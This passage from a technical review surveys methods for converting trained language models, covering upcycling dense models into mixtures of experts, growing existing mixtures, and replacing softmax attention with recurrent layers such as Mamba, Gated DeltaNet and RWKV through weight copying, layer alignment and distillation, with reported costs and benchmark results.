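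The OLMoE result is still only one experiment, and it used plain copies. Muennighoff and colleagues tried adding noise to the copied weights, which didn't help, but they didn't try Drop-Upcycling. In Nakamura and colleagues' tests, that method stayed ahead of from-scratch training for 500 billion tokens. He and colleagues at NVIDIA reported gains from upcycling a 15-billion-parameter model, but these don't contradict the OLMoE result, because they compared their mixture with further dense training, not with a mixture trained from scratch. The training log from Lou and colleagues gives the OLMoE result limited support. Over roughly the first 150 billion tokens, the lead of plain copying over random weights shrank from 1.12 to 0.30 in training loss, though other figures in that study are unreliable.

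Upcycling also ties the new model to old design decisions. Ai2's dense model lacked a normalization step for queries and keys and used a form of random initialization that made long training less stable. Both mixtures in the test had these weaknesses, to keep the comparison fair. A developer who starts from scratch can fix them, so the experiment may understate the advantage of training from scratch.

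Ai2 still trains its mixture-of-experts models from scratch. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) justify this with the OLMoE result rather than a new test. The upcycled model stayed ahead of the one trained from scratch for about 500 billion tokens, but the original OLMoE recipe called for 5 trillion. They add that upcycling may be worthwhile when a compatible dense model exists and the further training is short.

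### Growing a model that is already a mixture

Two larger studies favour reuse, but both start from a mixture of experts instead of a dense model.

In the Amazon study *Expert Upcycling*, Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer on 380 billion tokens, then copied experts until each layer had 64. This took the model from about 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. They made more copies of the experts with larger gradients, whose weights affect the loss most. Each copy kept its original's router weights, with a little noise added in the router to separate the two. The model still ran two experts per token, so the arithmetic per token stayed the same.

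After training on another 190 billion tokens, the grown model had a validation loss of 1.305, against 1.308 for a 64-expert model trained from scratch on all 570 billion tokens. The grown model took 27,888 GPU hours in total, 32% fewer than the 41,328 for the model trained from scratch. If the 32-expert model already exists, only the last 190 billion tokens count, and the saving rises to 67%.

The 32% saving is in time only. Both models did about the same amount of arithmetic, since they processed the same number of tokens with the same number of active parameters. A training step took 2.2 seconds with 32 experts and 4.2 seconds with 64, because the smaller mixture's weights took up less memory and needed less communication between chips. Better software could narrow that difference. Tao and colleagues rebuilt Ai2's training system because they had seen the same slowdown as they added experts.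 The 67% saving depends less on software, since most of it comes from skipping two thirds of the tokens.

The shorter run also did worse on benchmarks than its loss figures suggest. The grown model averaged 52.1 on 11 benchmarks, against 53.4 for the from-scratch model, and scored 28.0 against 33.8 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. When Dwivedi and colleagues doubled the further training to 380 billion tokens, the grown model nearly caught up, at 56.4 against 56.7. They quote the 32% saving for this longer run too, but their own formula gives about 24%, or 50% if the first model's training is not counted.

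The other study went up to 70 billion parameters. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, call their method orthogonal growth because it enlarges a mixture in two independent directions, depth and number of experts. They started with a 17-billion-parameter mixture and proceeded in stages:

1. They trained it on 600 billion tokens.
2. They doubled the number of layers from 28 to 56 by placing a copy of each layer directly after the original, which gave 35 billion parameters, and trained on 300 billion tokens.
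3. They doubled the experts in each layer from 96 to 192, with slight noise in the copies, which gave 70 billion parameters, and trained on 100 billion tokens.

The final model averaged 64.2% on their benchmarks, 6.2 points more than a model trained from scratch with as much compute as was spent after the first stage. The 10.6% improvement in the abstract is the same gap in relative terms. Unlike Amazon's method, this one increases the compute needed to run the model, because it doubles both the number of layers and the number of experts that run per token.

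That comparison doesn't count the compute spent on the grown model's first 600 billion tokens. In a smaller experiment, growing from 3 billion to 6 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues also compared models at equal total compute. The advantage mostly disappeared. Grown models did about as well as the from-scratch model or slightly better, but did worse when growth came so late that little compute remained.

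The same small experiment shows a trade-off like the one in the scaling law. Wang and colleagues grew the 3-billion-parameter model at different points in its training and gave every version the same extra compute. The version grown after 8,000 steps improved from 35.7% to 42.1%. The version grown after 96,000 steps improved only from 46.2% to 48.5%, but with this limited budget its higher starting score outweighed its slower learning, and it finished 6.4 points ahead.

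### Why a mixture may be easier to grow

A trained mixture-of-experts model already has experts that differ and a router trained to choose among them. Doubling the number of experts therefore creates pairs of similar experts, whereas upcycling a dense model creates a layer of identical experts with an untrained router.

Dwivedi and colleagues add an argument about capacity. They derive an upper bound on how much worse the grown model's loss is, averaged over training, than that of a model which had its full size from the start:

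$$\text{gap}\;\le\; f\,\bigl(L^*_{\text{small}}-L^*_{\text{large}}\bigr)+\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{copied}}-\theta^*\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_{\text{random}}-\theta^*\rVert^2}{2H}$$

In the first term, *f* is the share of training spent at the smaller size, with each step weighted by its learning rate, and the bracket is the difference between the best losses the two sizes can reach. The second term compares the new experts' starting distance from their best weights *θ*\* when they are copied and when they are random. *H* is the sum of the learning rates. If the copies start closer, this term is negative and can cancel the first. The proof assumes a convex loss, which transformers don't have, so the bound is only a guide. It suggests that doubling the number of experts in a mixture should work better than converting a dense model directly into a very sparse one.

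A direct test on small models supports this. Dwivedi and colleagues built the same target mixtures in two ways, by doubling a smaller mixture and by copying a dense model. When one expert in four ran for each token, the doubled mixture reached a loss of 3.061, the copied dense model 3.087 and a model trained from scratch 3.056. When only about one in 32 ran, the losses were 2.808, 3.049 and 2.788. In the sparser target, the copied dense model's gap to training from scratch was 0.261, up from 0.031, while the doubled mixture's gap rose from 0.005 to 0.020.

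We don't yet know whether growing a mixture avoids the limit or only postpones it. Amazon's starting model had about 380 tokens of training per active parameter, compared with 2,000 for the dense model in the OLMoE test, and neither study continued for trillions of tokens after growth. Growth alone doesn't remove the limit. When Liew and Kato doubled a dense model from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters, training from scratch eventually did better. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, which tested dense language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Doubling gave the most reliable speedups, the benefit shrank as training got longer, and beyond some growth factor training from scratch was better.

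### How much further training it takes

Upcycling can require a lot of compute even when the first model's training isn't counted. In a 1-billion-parameter test by Dwivedi and colleagues, their method closed 35% of the gap between a small mixture and a from-scratch one of twice the size with further training equal to a tenth of the original run, and 98% with a second run as long as the first. Wang and colleagues likewise advise using at least the same order of compute after growth as before it to match a from-scratch model trained with the same total compute.

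The amount of further training a dense model needs may grow quickly with its size. Liew and colleagues applied their scaling law to Meta's Llama 2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters and were each trained on 2 trillion tokens. They estimate that the best amount of further training rises with the 1.8th power of the dense model's size. A model with ten times the parameters would then need about 60 times the tokens, and each token would take ten times as much compute to process. The exponent is very uncertain because the Llama 2 models are up to 70 times larger than the models used to fit the law.

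## Replacing softmax attention with a recurrent layer

Upcycling leaves attention unchanged, while the other main conversion replaces it with a recurrent layer. One change to the attention formula turns attention into a recurrence, so a recurrent layer can start from weights trained for attention.

### From a weighted average to a running total

Softmax attention gives each earlier token a score of exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*) and divides it by the sum of all the scores. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced this score with φ(*q*)·φ(*k*). The function φ is a feature map. It turns a query or a key into another vector, usually one with no negative entries, so that the scores don't become negative. The output is then

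$$o_t=\frac{\sum_{i\le t}\bigl(\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)\bigr)\,v_i}{\sum_{i\le t}\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)}$$

The exponential tied each query to each key, so the model had to compute every pair separately. In the new score, the query is just a factor that all the terms share, and it can move outside both sums:

$$o_t=\frac{\Bigl(\sum_{i\le t}v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}\Bigr)\phi(q_t)}{\Bigl(\sum_{i\le t}\phi(k_i)\Bigr)\cdot\phi(q_t)}$$

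Neither sum in brackets depends on the current query. The model can therefore keep both as running totals and add one term to each for every new token:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t\,\phi(k_t)^{\top},\qquad z_t=z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t),\qquad o_t=\frac{S_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t\cdot\phi(q_t)}$$

The state *S* is a matrix with one row for each entry of the value and one column for each entry of φ(*k*), so its size stays the same as the sequence gets longer. The vector *z* only makes the weights add up to one, and many later designs drop it.

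For a small example, let the values be single numbers and let φ(*k*) have two entries. The first token has φ(*k*₁) = (1, 0) and *v*₁ = 4. The second has φ(*k*₂) = (0, 1) and *v*₂ = 10. Then

$$S_1=(4,0),\qquad S_2=(4,0)+(0,10)=(4,10),\qquad z_2=(1,1)$$

A query with φ(*q*) = (1, 3) gives

$$o=\frac{4\times1+10\times3}{1\times1+1\times3}=\frac{34}{4}=8.5$$

The first formula gives the same answer. The query's scores for the two tokens are 1 and 3, so their weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the output is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.5. But the recurrent layer keeps only the totals and discards the individual tokens, so *S* would still contain two numbers after ten thousand tokens.

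The step from the sum to the recurrence is exact, so the approximation comes from the choice of φ. A feature map that reproduces the exponential exactly needs infinitely many features, because the series *e*ˢ = 1 + *s* + *s*²/2 + … has infinitely many terms. The squared term alone needs a feature for every pair of entries in the key. For keys of length 128, stopping at that term already takes 1 + 128 + 128² = 16,513 features. Katharopoulos and colleagues instead used a map that keeps the vector's number of entries, replacing each entry *x* with *x* + 1 if *x* is positive and with *e*ˣ otherwise.

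### Overwriting and forgetting

A running total never removes anything. Suppose a third token has the same key as the first, (1, 0), but a value of 6, as when a text corrects a number it gave earlier. The state becomes (10, 10) and *z* becomes (2, 1), so a query for that key returns 10/2 = 5, the average of the old and new values. Keys that are similar but not identical also interfere with each other. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks* that the state can keep only as many fully separate keys as a key has entries, so collisions are unavoidable in a long text.

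The delta rule reads out what the state holds under the current key and removes some of it before writing:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}\bigl(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\bigr)+\beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Here *k* is the key after any feature map, scaled to length 1, and *I* is the identity matrix. In the example, β = 1 erases the 4 and writes the 6, which gives (0, 10) + (6, 0) = (6, 10). With β = 0.5, the result is (5, 10), halfway between the old and new values. The entry for the other key stays at 10 in both cases.

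Mamba-2, a state-space model from 2024, handles the problem differently. It multiplies the whole state by a number α between 0 and 1 at every step, so all the old content fades together. That clears the state quickly but can't remove one item and spare the rest. The delta rule has the opposite weakness, because it changes only one key at a time and can't clear the state when the text moves to a new subject. Yang and colleagues combined the two in the gated delta rule:

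$$S_t=\alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\bigl(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\bigr)+\beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Small learned layers compute both gates from the current token. The decay gate α sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. When α is near 0, the layer erases almost all of the old state, and when α is near 1, the update is close to the plain delta rule. The write gate β sets how far the new value replaces the old one under the same key. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the example ends at (6, 5), with the new value fully written and the unrelated value halved.

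Yang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with each rule and tested them on finding a number in a text of about 4,000 tokens. Gated DeltaNet, the model with both gates, succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for Mamba-2 and 18.6% for the delta rule alone. In a simpler password test at 8,000 tokens, the delta rule alone did best at 98.8%, followed by Gated DeltaNet at 91.8% and Mamba-2 at 30.4%. Decay therefore makes it harder for a model to retain one item over a long text.

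To train such layers in parallel, developers usually split the text into chunks, use attention-like matrix products inside each chunk, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next. *SinkState* (2026) describes the whole family as one process and says later variants change only how old information is removed from the state.

### Which weights go where

Mamba has its own notation, with *y* for the output and *h* for the state:

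$$y_t=C_t^{\top}h_t\quad\text{with}\quad h_t=B_t x_t+A_t h_{t-1}$$

If *A* leaves the state unchanged, the recurrence is linear attention in different notation. *B* corresponds to the key and determines where in the state the layer writes. The input *x* corresponds to the value, which is what the layer writes, and *C* corresponds to the query, which reads the state. *The Mamba in the Llama* (Wang, Paliotta and colleagues, 2024) used this correspondence to initialize a Mamba layer with trained attention weights.

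| Trained attention weights | Job in the recurrent layer | Part of Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix | Reads from the state | *C* |
| Key matrix | Chooses where to write | *B* |
| Value matrix | Supplies what to write | Input *x* |
| Output matrix | Merges the heads | Output projection |
| None | Sets how the state changes over time | *A* and the step size Δ |

The same copying works for other recurrent layers, including Gated DeltaNet and xLSTM in *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026). When several attention heads share keys and values, *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives each recurrent head its own copy, because a recurrent layer has no KV cache to shrink.

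Simply deleting the softmax gave poor results, so Wang, Paliotta and colleagues used the copied weights only as a starting point and gave the new layers a larger state. They converted half of the attention layers, trained the model, and then converted half of the remainder. They froze the feed-forward layers during the first phase of training because they assumed that most of the model's knowledge was there. They trained first on chat prompts with answers written by the original model, then on ordinary instruction data, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers.

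Making each hybrid this way in 2024 took about 20 billion tokens and less than five days on eight A100 GPUs. The original model, Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, scored 8.00 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten. When Mamba-2 layers replaced half of the attention layers, the converted model scored 7.32. It scored 6.74 with a quarter of the attention layers left, 6.48 with an eighth and 5.64 with none. At the time, the method could produce a good hybrid but not a good purely recurrent model.

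The new model probably benefits less from inheriting attention weights than from inheriting feed-forward weights. In *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) copied only the query, key and value matrices into image classifiers with linear attention and initialized everything else randomly. Compared with fully random initialization, this raised one design's ImageNet accuracy from 79.6% to 79.8% and lowered another's from 76.5% to 75.6%. Copying the feed-forward layers brought most of the benefit. These classifiers trained for hundreds of passes over their data, which is long enough to erase the advantage of better initial weights, so copied attention weights may well matter more in the short training runs used to convert language models.

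The correspondence is also useful when the shapes don't match and the weights can't be copied. In *Attention Bridge*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started a small Mamba image classifier from random weights and trained its *B* and *C* to predict a transformer's keys and queries through a small extra network, which they then discarded. With a tenth of ImageNet's training images, the classifier reached 49.2% accuracy, compared with 42.0% when trained only to imitate the transformer's final answers.

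### Matching layers before predictions

After copying, the new layers still don't do what the old ones did. Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, proposed to repair the model from the inside out, in a method with the name MOHAWK. They started from the fact that attention and Mamba-2 both mix tokens by means of a table of weights, in which row *i*, column *j* states how much token *i* takes from token *j*. In attention, the entry is the softmax share. In the recurrent layer, it is the query–key product multiplied by all the decays between the two tokens. MOHAWK has three stages:

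1. Train each recurrent layer until its table is close to the attention layer's table (80 million tokens).
2. Train each recurrent layer to produce the same output as the attention layer it replaces (160 million tokens).
3. Copy the remaining weights from the teacher, then train the whole model to match the teacher's next-token probabilities (2.76 billion tokens).

In the first two stages, every layer receives the input that the corresponding teacher layer would receive. The layers can therefore train in parallel, and errors in one layer don't affect the input of the next.

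Bick and colleagues converted Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, and tested which stages mattered. Every version in the table used 5 billion tokens in total, and the scores are averages over six tests of common sense and language understanding. The last column shows a control that has the teacher's architecture but starts with random attention weights.

| Stages | No attention layers kept | Four of 24 kept | Control, all attention |
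|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 54.5% | 60.4% | 59.9% |
| Layer outputs only | 53.3% | 58.1% | 63.1% |
| Layer outputs, then predictions | 62.3% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| All three stages | 62.7% | 64.0% | 64.9% |

The teacher scored 64.9%. Nothing about the control's architecture prevents it from matching the teacher, yet it scored only 59.9% when trained on predictions alone. Much of the accuracy lost in the predictions-only row therefore comes from the difficulty of training new layers inside a finished model, and less from the limits of recurrence. A layer in the middle of the model gets only an indirect signal from an error in the final prediction, whereas layer matching gives it its own target.

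The final stage usually minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's next-token distribution is from the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t\sum_w p_T(w\mid x_{\le t})\,\log\frac{p_T(w\mid x_{\le t})}{p_\theta(w\mid x_{\le t})}$$

- *x* is the training text up to position *t*, and *w* runs over every token in the vocabulary.
- *p*_T is the probability that the frozen teacher gives to *w* as the next token.
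- *p*_θ is the student's probability for the same token, and θ stands for the student's weights.

The loss is zero only when the two distributions are identical. "Forward" means that the teacher's probabilities weight the sum. The loss is therefore large if the student assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, but much smaller if it assigns a little probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Bick and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, which differs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so the training is the same.

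Some developers skip layer matching. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) converts Qwen3-4B and Granite-4.1-3B in a single stage with the forward KL loss. Those students are hybrids, which seem to need the earlier stages less. In the MOHAWK table, the two earlier stages add 8.2 points for the purely recurrent model but only 3.6 for the hybrid.

### The RADLADS recipe

Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, turned this into a cheap procedure for large models. They converted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and kept no softmax attention at all. The new layers are variants of RWKV, a family of recurrent architectures. After copying the query, key, value and output matrices, they trained in three steps:

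| Step | What trains | Target | Tokens | Length of each text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Layer alignment | New layers | Outputs of the teacher's attention layers | 100 million | 512 tokens |
| 2. Distillation | Whole model | Teacher's next-token probabilities | 250–700 million | 512 tokens |
| 3. Fine-tuning | Whole model | The actual next token, with no teacher | 100 million | 16,384 tokens |

The last step exists because the model from step 2 makes poor use of long texts. It comes last partly because the teacher is no longer in memory by then, which leaves room for longer inputs. In a later version of the recipe, distillation on texts of 4,096 tokens largely replaces the last two steps.

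The whole conversion takes 350 to 700 million tokens, which is less than 0.005% of what Alibaba used to train the originals. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the first step took about 7.5 hours and the second about 54 on eight AMD MI300X GPUs, and Goldstein and colleagues put the total cost below $2,000. At six operations per parameter per token, plus a third for the teacher, 700 million tokens come to

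$$8\times 72\cdot10^{9}\times 7\cdot10^{8}\approx 4\cdot10^{20}\ \text{operations}$$

Marco-Mini, Alibaba's upcycled model with only 0.86 billion active parameters, needed about 65 times as much further training as this conversion. But upcycling is meant to improve a model, while this conversion only has to restore what the model could already do.

RADLADS restored most of the original models' performance on short tests. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 77.5% on MMLU, against 83.4% for the original. The best 7-billion-parameter version scored 68.2%, against 71.7%. Earlier purely recurrent conversions had done much worse on MMLU. By Goldstein and colleagues' measurements, the Llama 3 conversion from *The Mamba in the Llama* scored 45.2%, against its teacher's 63.9%, and the MOHAWK model scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing among four answers. The MOHAWK model's weakness didn't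 show up in the six tests in its paper. The RADLADS models lose more performance on long texts and multi-step reasoning than on MMLU.

Goldstein and colleagues also published a list of what failed, which is unusually useful:

- **No layer alignment.** The model's loss stopped falling at a higher level, and longer training didn't help.
- **Matching the attention tables first.** This stage of MOHAWK brought no gain in speed or final loss, so they dropped it. Bick and colleagues had also found only a small benefit, about half a point.
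- **Random attention weights.** The results were "consistently worse yet surprisingly reasonable", which fits the evidence from image models that most of the knowledge is elsewhere.
- **Frozen feed-forward layers.** Freezing them during distillation made the model significantly worse. Bick and colleagues had been able to freeze theirs without much harm.
- **Larger batches.** The number of updates mattered more than the amount of text in each one.

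They attribute the fourth result to the recurrent layers using the entries of the internal vectors a little differently, so that the rest of the model has to adapt. But they kept the learning rate low in the last two steps, near the teacher's final rate, to avoid overwriting the teacher's knowledge.

The choice of recurrent layer made a large difference to accuracy. With the same 7-billion-parameter teacher, plain linear attention scored 54.9% on MMLU, compared with 65.7% for an RWKV-6 layer and 68.2% for an RWKV-7 layer, which uses a generalised delta rule. A normalization step common in recurrent models made training unstable from about 14 billion parameters upward, so Goldstein and colleagues redesigned the layers without it. They expect every new architecture to need similarly careful testing, which the $2,000 conversion cost does not include.

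Researchers now use the same order of steps to make hybrids. Chen, Thai and colleagues convert the Qwen3 models with 2.3 billion tokens, including about 1 billion each for distillation and long-text fine-tuning. After the alignment step, they choose which attention layers to keep. By their count, earlier hybrid methods used between 7 and 400 billion tokens.

### Giving the new parts a sensible start

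Some parts of a recurrent layer, such as the decay and the gates, don't exist in attention, so they can't be copied from the transformer. Copying doesn't supply a good feature map either. Researchers usually give all of these standard starting values and let training correct them, but two recent studies suggest that this wastes a lot of training.

*Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, converts attention to Mamba in two steps. The first step replaces softmax attention with linear attention that uses a learned feature map, φ(*x*) = σ(*Wx* + *b*), where σ is a simple non-linear function. This step trains only the map, to reproduce the teacher's layer outputs, and keeps everything else frozen. Softmax can put nearly all the weight on one token. Fixed maps tend to lose these sharp peaks, and a learned map can imitate them better. Kasai and colleagues (2021)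 also used a learned map but did not train it in a separate stage.

The second stage initialises a Mamba-2 layer from the linear attention, with *B* set to φ(*k*), *C* to φ(*q*) and the input to *v*. The decay starts at 1, and the convolution and output gate start as operations that change nothing, so the new layer initially computes exactly what the linear attention did. A well-made upcycled mixture similarly starts with the dense model's behaviour. The model then trains on ordinary next-token prediction and can learn to use the decay, convolution and gate.

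Moudgil and colleagues applied this to Pythia-1B, an open transformer trained on 300 billion tokens, and allotted 10 billion tokens to each conversion.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, the teacher | 13.86 |
| Both stages, with 10% of tokens in the first | 14.01 |
| Both stages, with 50% of tokens in the first | 14.47 |
| Linear attention throughout, without Mamba's extra parts | 14.89 |
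| Second stage only | 15.74 |
| First stage only | 25.71 |
| Direct distillation into Mamba | over 100 |

These are corrected figures. An error in the first version of the paper kept the decay gates from training properly, so the team repeated every experiment.

The learned feature map explains only a small part of the very large gap between the last row and the others, since the model still reached 15.74 without the first stage. The closer fit between the two layer types, with gates that start out neutral, probably accounts for most of the improvement. The 14.01 makes the student look somewhat better than it is, because the test text came from the same web collection that the student had just trained on for 10 billion tokens, while the teacher had no such preparation. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, the student scored 42.4% and the teacher 47.2%.

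The benefit of conversion depends on the length of the text. For one text of 16,000 tokens, the student stores 32 mebibytes, compared with 2,048 mebibytes for Pythia's KV cache. More texts therefore fit in a GPU's memory, so one GPU can produce 8.5 times as many tokens per second with the student at that length. At 1,000 tokens, the student is a third slower than Pythia.

Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Alibaba's Qwen3.5, has more to initialize than Mamba-2. Besides the decay, it has the write gate and an output gate, which scales the layer's output. In *Taylor-Calibrate*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that initializing these randomly is harmful because the state may forget everything at once, or the layer may feed noise to all the layers above it. They derive better initial values from the teacher's attention.

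For each head, they measure how many tokens back it looks on average, *d*, and choose the decay so that half of the state survives for that long:

$$\alpha^{d}=\tfrac12\quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha=2^{-1/d}$$

A head that looks back 10 tokens on average gets α = 0.933, and one that looks back 1,000 gets α = 0.9993. The method also scores how concentrated each head's attention is compared with others in its layer, from *c* = 0 to *c* = 1. It sets the write gate to β = 0.3 + 0.4*c*, so heads that pick out a few tokens write more strongly. Finally, it rescales the value matrix to match the teacher's output, starts the output gate near zero, and runs a brief round of layer alignment.

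They tested the parts of this method on a hybrid built from Qwen2.5-3B, before any distillation. With copied weights alone, its perplexity was 37,337. The formulas reduced this to 22,471, but setting the output gate to zero did just as well. Alignment without the formulas reduced it to 2,016, and alignment with them reduced it to 424. The formulas apparently help little by themselves but give alignment a much better starting point. The model was still broken at a perplexity of 424, with an average benchmark score of 32.1%, compared with 30.9% for copying alone.

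With their method, Zhou and colleagues needed between 4.9 and 9.2 times fewer distillation tokens, in a selection of runs, to reach the same quality as with default starting values. After 100 million tokens of training, a hybrid from Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 62.6% on short tests with the method and 37.2% without it. Most of the difference had gone by 700 million tokens, when a hybrid from Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% with the method and 69.4% without it, compared with 70.7% for the original model. Better starting values therefore mainly reduce the training needed, at least for hybrids of up to 8 billion parameters, the only kind that Zhou and colleagues tested.

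## Keeping some attention layers

Most of the conversions that came close to their originals were hybrids. Better training can improve how a recurrent layer uses its state, but the state's size stays fixed.

### Why a fixed-size state loses details

Suppose a recurrent model reads *n* tokens and only then gets a question such as "What was token 4,517?" Two texts that lead to the same state also lead to the same answers. To answer every such question correctly, the model therefore needs a different state for every possible text. A state of *M* bits has 2^*M* possible values, and a vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*^*n* texts, so

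$$2^M\ge V^n\quad\Rightarrow\quad M\ge n\log_2 V$$

The required size grows in proportion to the text, so a fixed state must fail at some length.

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove this by imagining two people. The first runs the model on the text and passes only the final state to the second, who adds the question and reads off the answer. If the answer were always right, the second person could recover the whole text from the state, which is too small to store an arbitrary text. Letting the model write out its reasoning first doesn't help, because whatever it writes after reading the text depends only on the state. The same limit applies to some tasks that don't look like recall, such as deciding whether a list of links between points forms a tree. A transformer of fixed size can solve all these tasks, though its cache grows with the text.

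Real models fail long before they reach this limit, because recurrent layers store information much less efficiently than the limit allows. A fully recurrent model with the shape of Qwen3-1.7B (28 layers, with 16 heads of width 128) has a state of about 117 million bits at 16 bits per number. Each token from Qwen3's vocabulary needs 17.2 bits, so the state could in principle hold almost 7 million arbitrary tokens. But when Chen and colleagues tested a purely recurrent conversion, it found a "needle" (a short fact hidden in a long text) 64% of the time at 8,000 tokens and 2% at 32,000.

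*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023) measured how much recall matters in ordinary text. It compared transformers with attention-free models of the time and singled out tokens that a model could copy from earlier in the text. For example, if an article has mentioned Tim Rice, "Rice" is easy to predict the next time "Tim" appears. Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap. At about 360 million parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 1.98 on these tokens, against 3.82 for the recurrent model RWKV. On all other tokens, RWKV was slightly better, at 10.51 against 10.62.

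Earlier synthetic tests didn't reveal this weakness because they had only one question per text and a small vocabulary. Arora and colleagues designed a harder test with several questions at varying positions. The models they tested predate Gated DeltaNet, so the exact size of the gap is out of date.

Newer recurrent layers still have this weakness. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) converted every layer of Qwen2.5-3B to Gated DeltaNet. The result scored 12% on RULER, a set of long-text retrieval tests, compared with 92% for the original. Such a loss hardly affects scores on common-sense tests. A converted model did well on them even when each layer had access to only the latest 16 tokens.

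### What a few attention layers restore

In theory, one attention layer is enough. Wen and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network with a single transformer layer on top can solve any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, provided the network writes out its steps. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

They also tested Phi-1.5 and its two MOHAWK conversions, one purely recurrent and one hybrid with four attention layers. Each question required two Wikipedia paragraphs, which they mixed with up to six irrelevant ones. The recurrent model's accuracy fell most as they added paragraphs, and the hybrid did much better. All three models' accuracy stayed stable when the two useful paragraphs always came last, so length alone didn't cause the drop.

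A few attention layers can help so much because only a few attention heads specialize in retrieval. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes two kinds that work together. In a price list with one item per line, a "gather" head collects each item and its price into a single vector, such as the one for the line break. A later "aggregate" head compares the question with these vectors and copies the price from the one that matches. Recurrent models learn a less precise version of the same procedure.

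### What the kept layers cost

A hybrid stores a growing cache for its attention layers and a fixed state for its recurrent ones. For one text of *T* tokens, the total in bytes is

$$M(T)=b\,\bigl[\,2K\,n_{kv}\,d\,T+(L-K)\,n_h\,d^2\,\bigr]$$

- *L* is the number of layers, and *K* is the number that keep attention.
- *n*_kv is the number of key-value heads in each attention layer, and the 2 counts keys and values separately.
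- *n*_h is the number of heads in each recurrent layer.
- *d* is the width of a head, so each recurrent head has a *d* × *d* state.
- *b* is the number of bytes per stored number.

A model with the shape of Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, 32 heads of width 128 and eight key-value heads. At two bytes per number, each attention layer needs 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes, or 4 kibibytes, per token. Each recurrent layer needs 32 × 128² × 2 bytes, or 1 mebibyte, however long the text is. A hybrid that keeps nine attention layers and makes the other 27 recurrent therefore needs 36 kibibytes per token plus a constant 27 mebibytes.

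| Length of text (tokens) | 36 attention layers | 9 attention and 27 recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 MiB | 31.5 MiB |
| 256 | 36 MiB | 36 MiB |
| 8,192 | 1,152 MiB | 315 MiB |
| 131,072 | 18 GiB | 4.5 GiB |
| 1,048,576 | 144 GiB | 36 GiB |

Below 256 tokens, the hybrid needs more memory than the original. On long texts, the saving approaches a limit of *L*/*K*, here a factor of four, but the hybrid's memory use still grows with every token. The only way to raise this limit is to keep a smaller share of attention layers. The very large converted model Ling 2.6 does this, with seven recurrent layers for each attention layer.

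The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in memory. In *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter hybrid that kept a quarter of its attention layers processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.2 times as fast as the original model and generated 256,000 tokens 1.6 times as fast.

### Choosing which layers to keep

The simplest rule is to space the attention layers evenly, for instance by keeping every fourth one. This requires no measurements, but the result depends on which layers happen to be kept. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) kept four evenly spaced attention layers of the 16 in Llama-3.2-1B. Counting from zero, keeping layers 2, 6, 10 and 14 preserved 98% of the original model's average score on retrieval-heavy tests, while keeping layers 1, 5, 9 and 13 preserved 89%.

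Li and colleagues rank the layers by training. They start from a fully recurrent student, restore the original attention in one layer, train the model briefly and measure its KL divergence from the teacher. They repeat this for every layer and keep attention in those that bring the student closest to the teacher. With a quarter of the layers kept, this did much better on RULER than even spacing:

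| Original model | Fully recurrent | Even spacing | KL-guided | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12% | 69% | 86% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 46% | 75% | 89% |

The opposite approach, starting with full attention and removing the least useful layers, gave only 50% for Llama. When most attention layers remain, other layers can probably make up for a missing one, which hides its importance.

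The ranking takes 700 million training tokens per layer. Chen and colleagues put the total for a 36-layer model at about 25 billion tokens, more than ten times what their own complete conversion uses. Li and colleagues give 5 to 6 billion for the selection. The lower figure may assume that training stops once the ranking settles, which they found could reduce the number of tokens by 58% to 74%.

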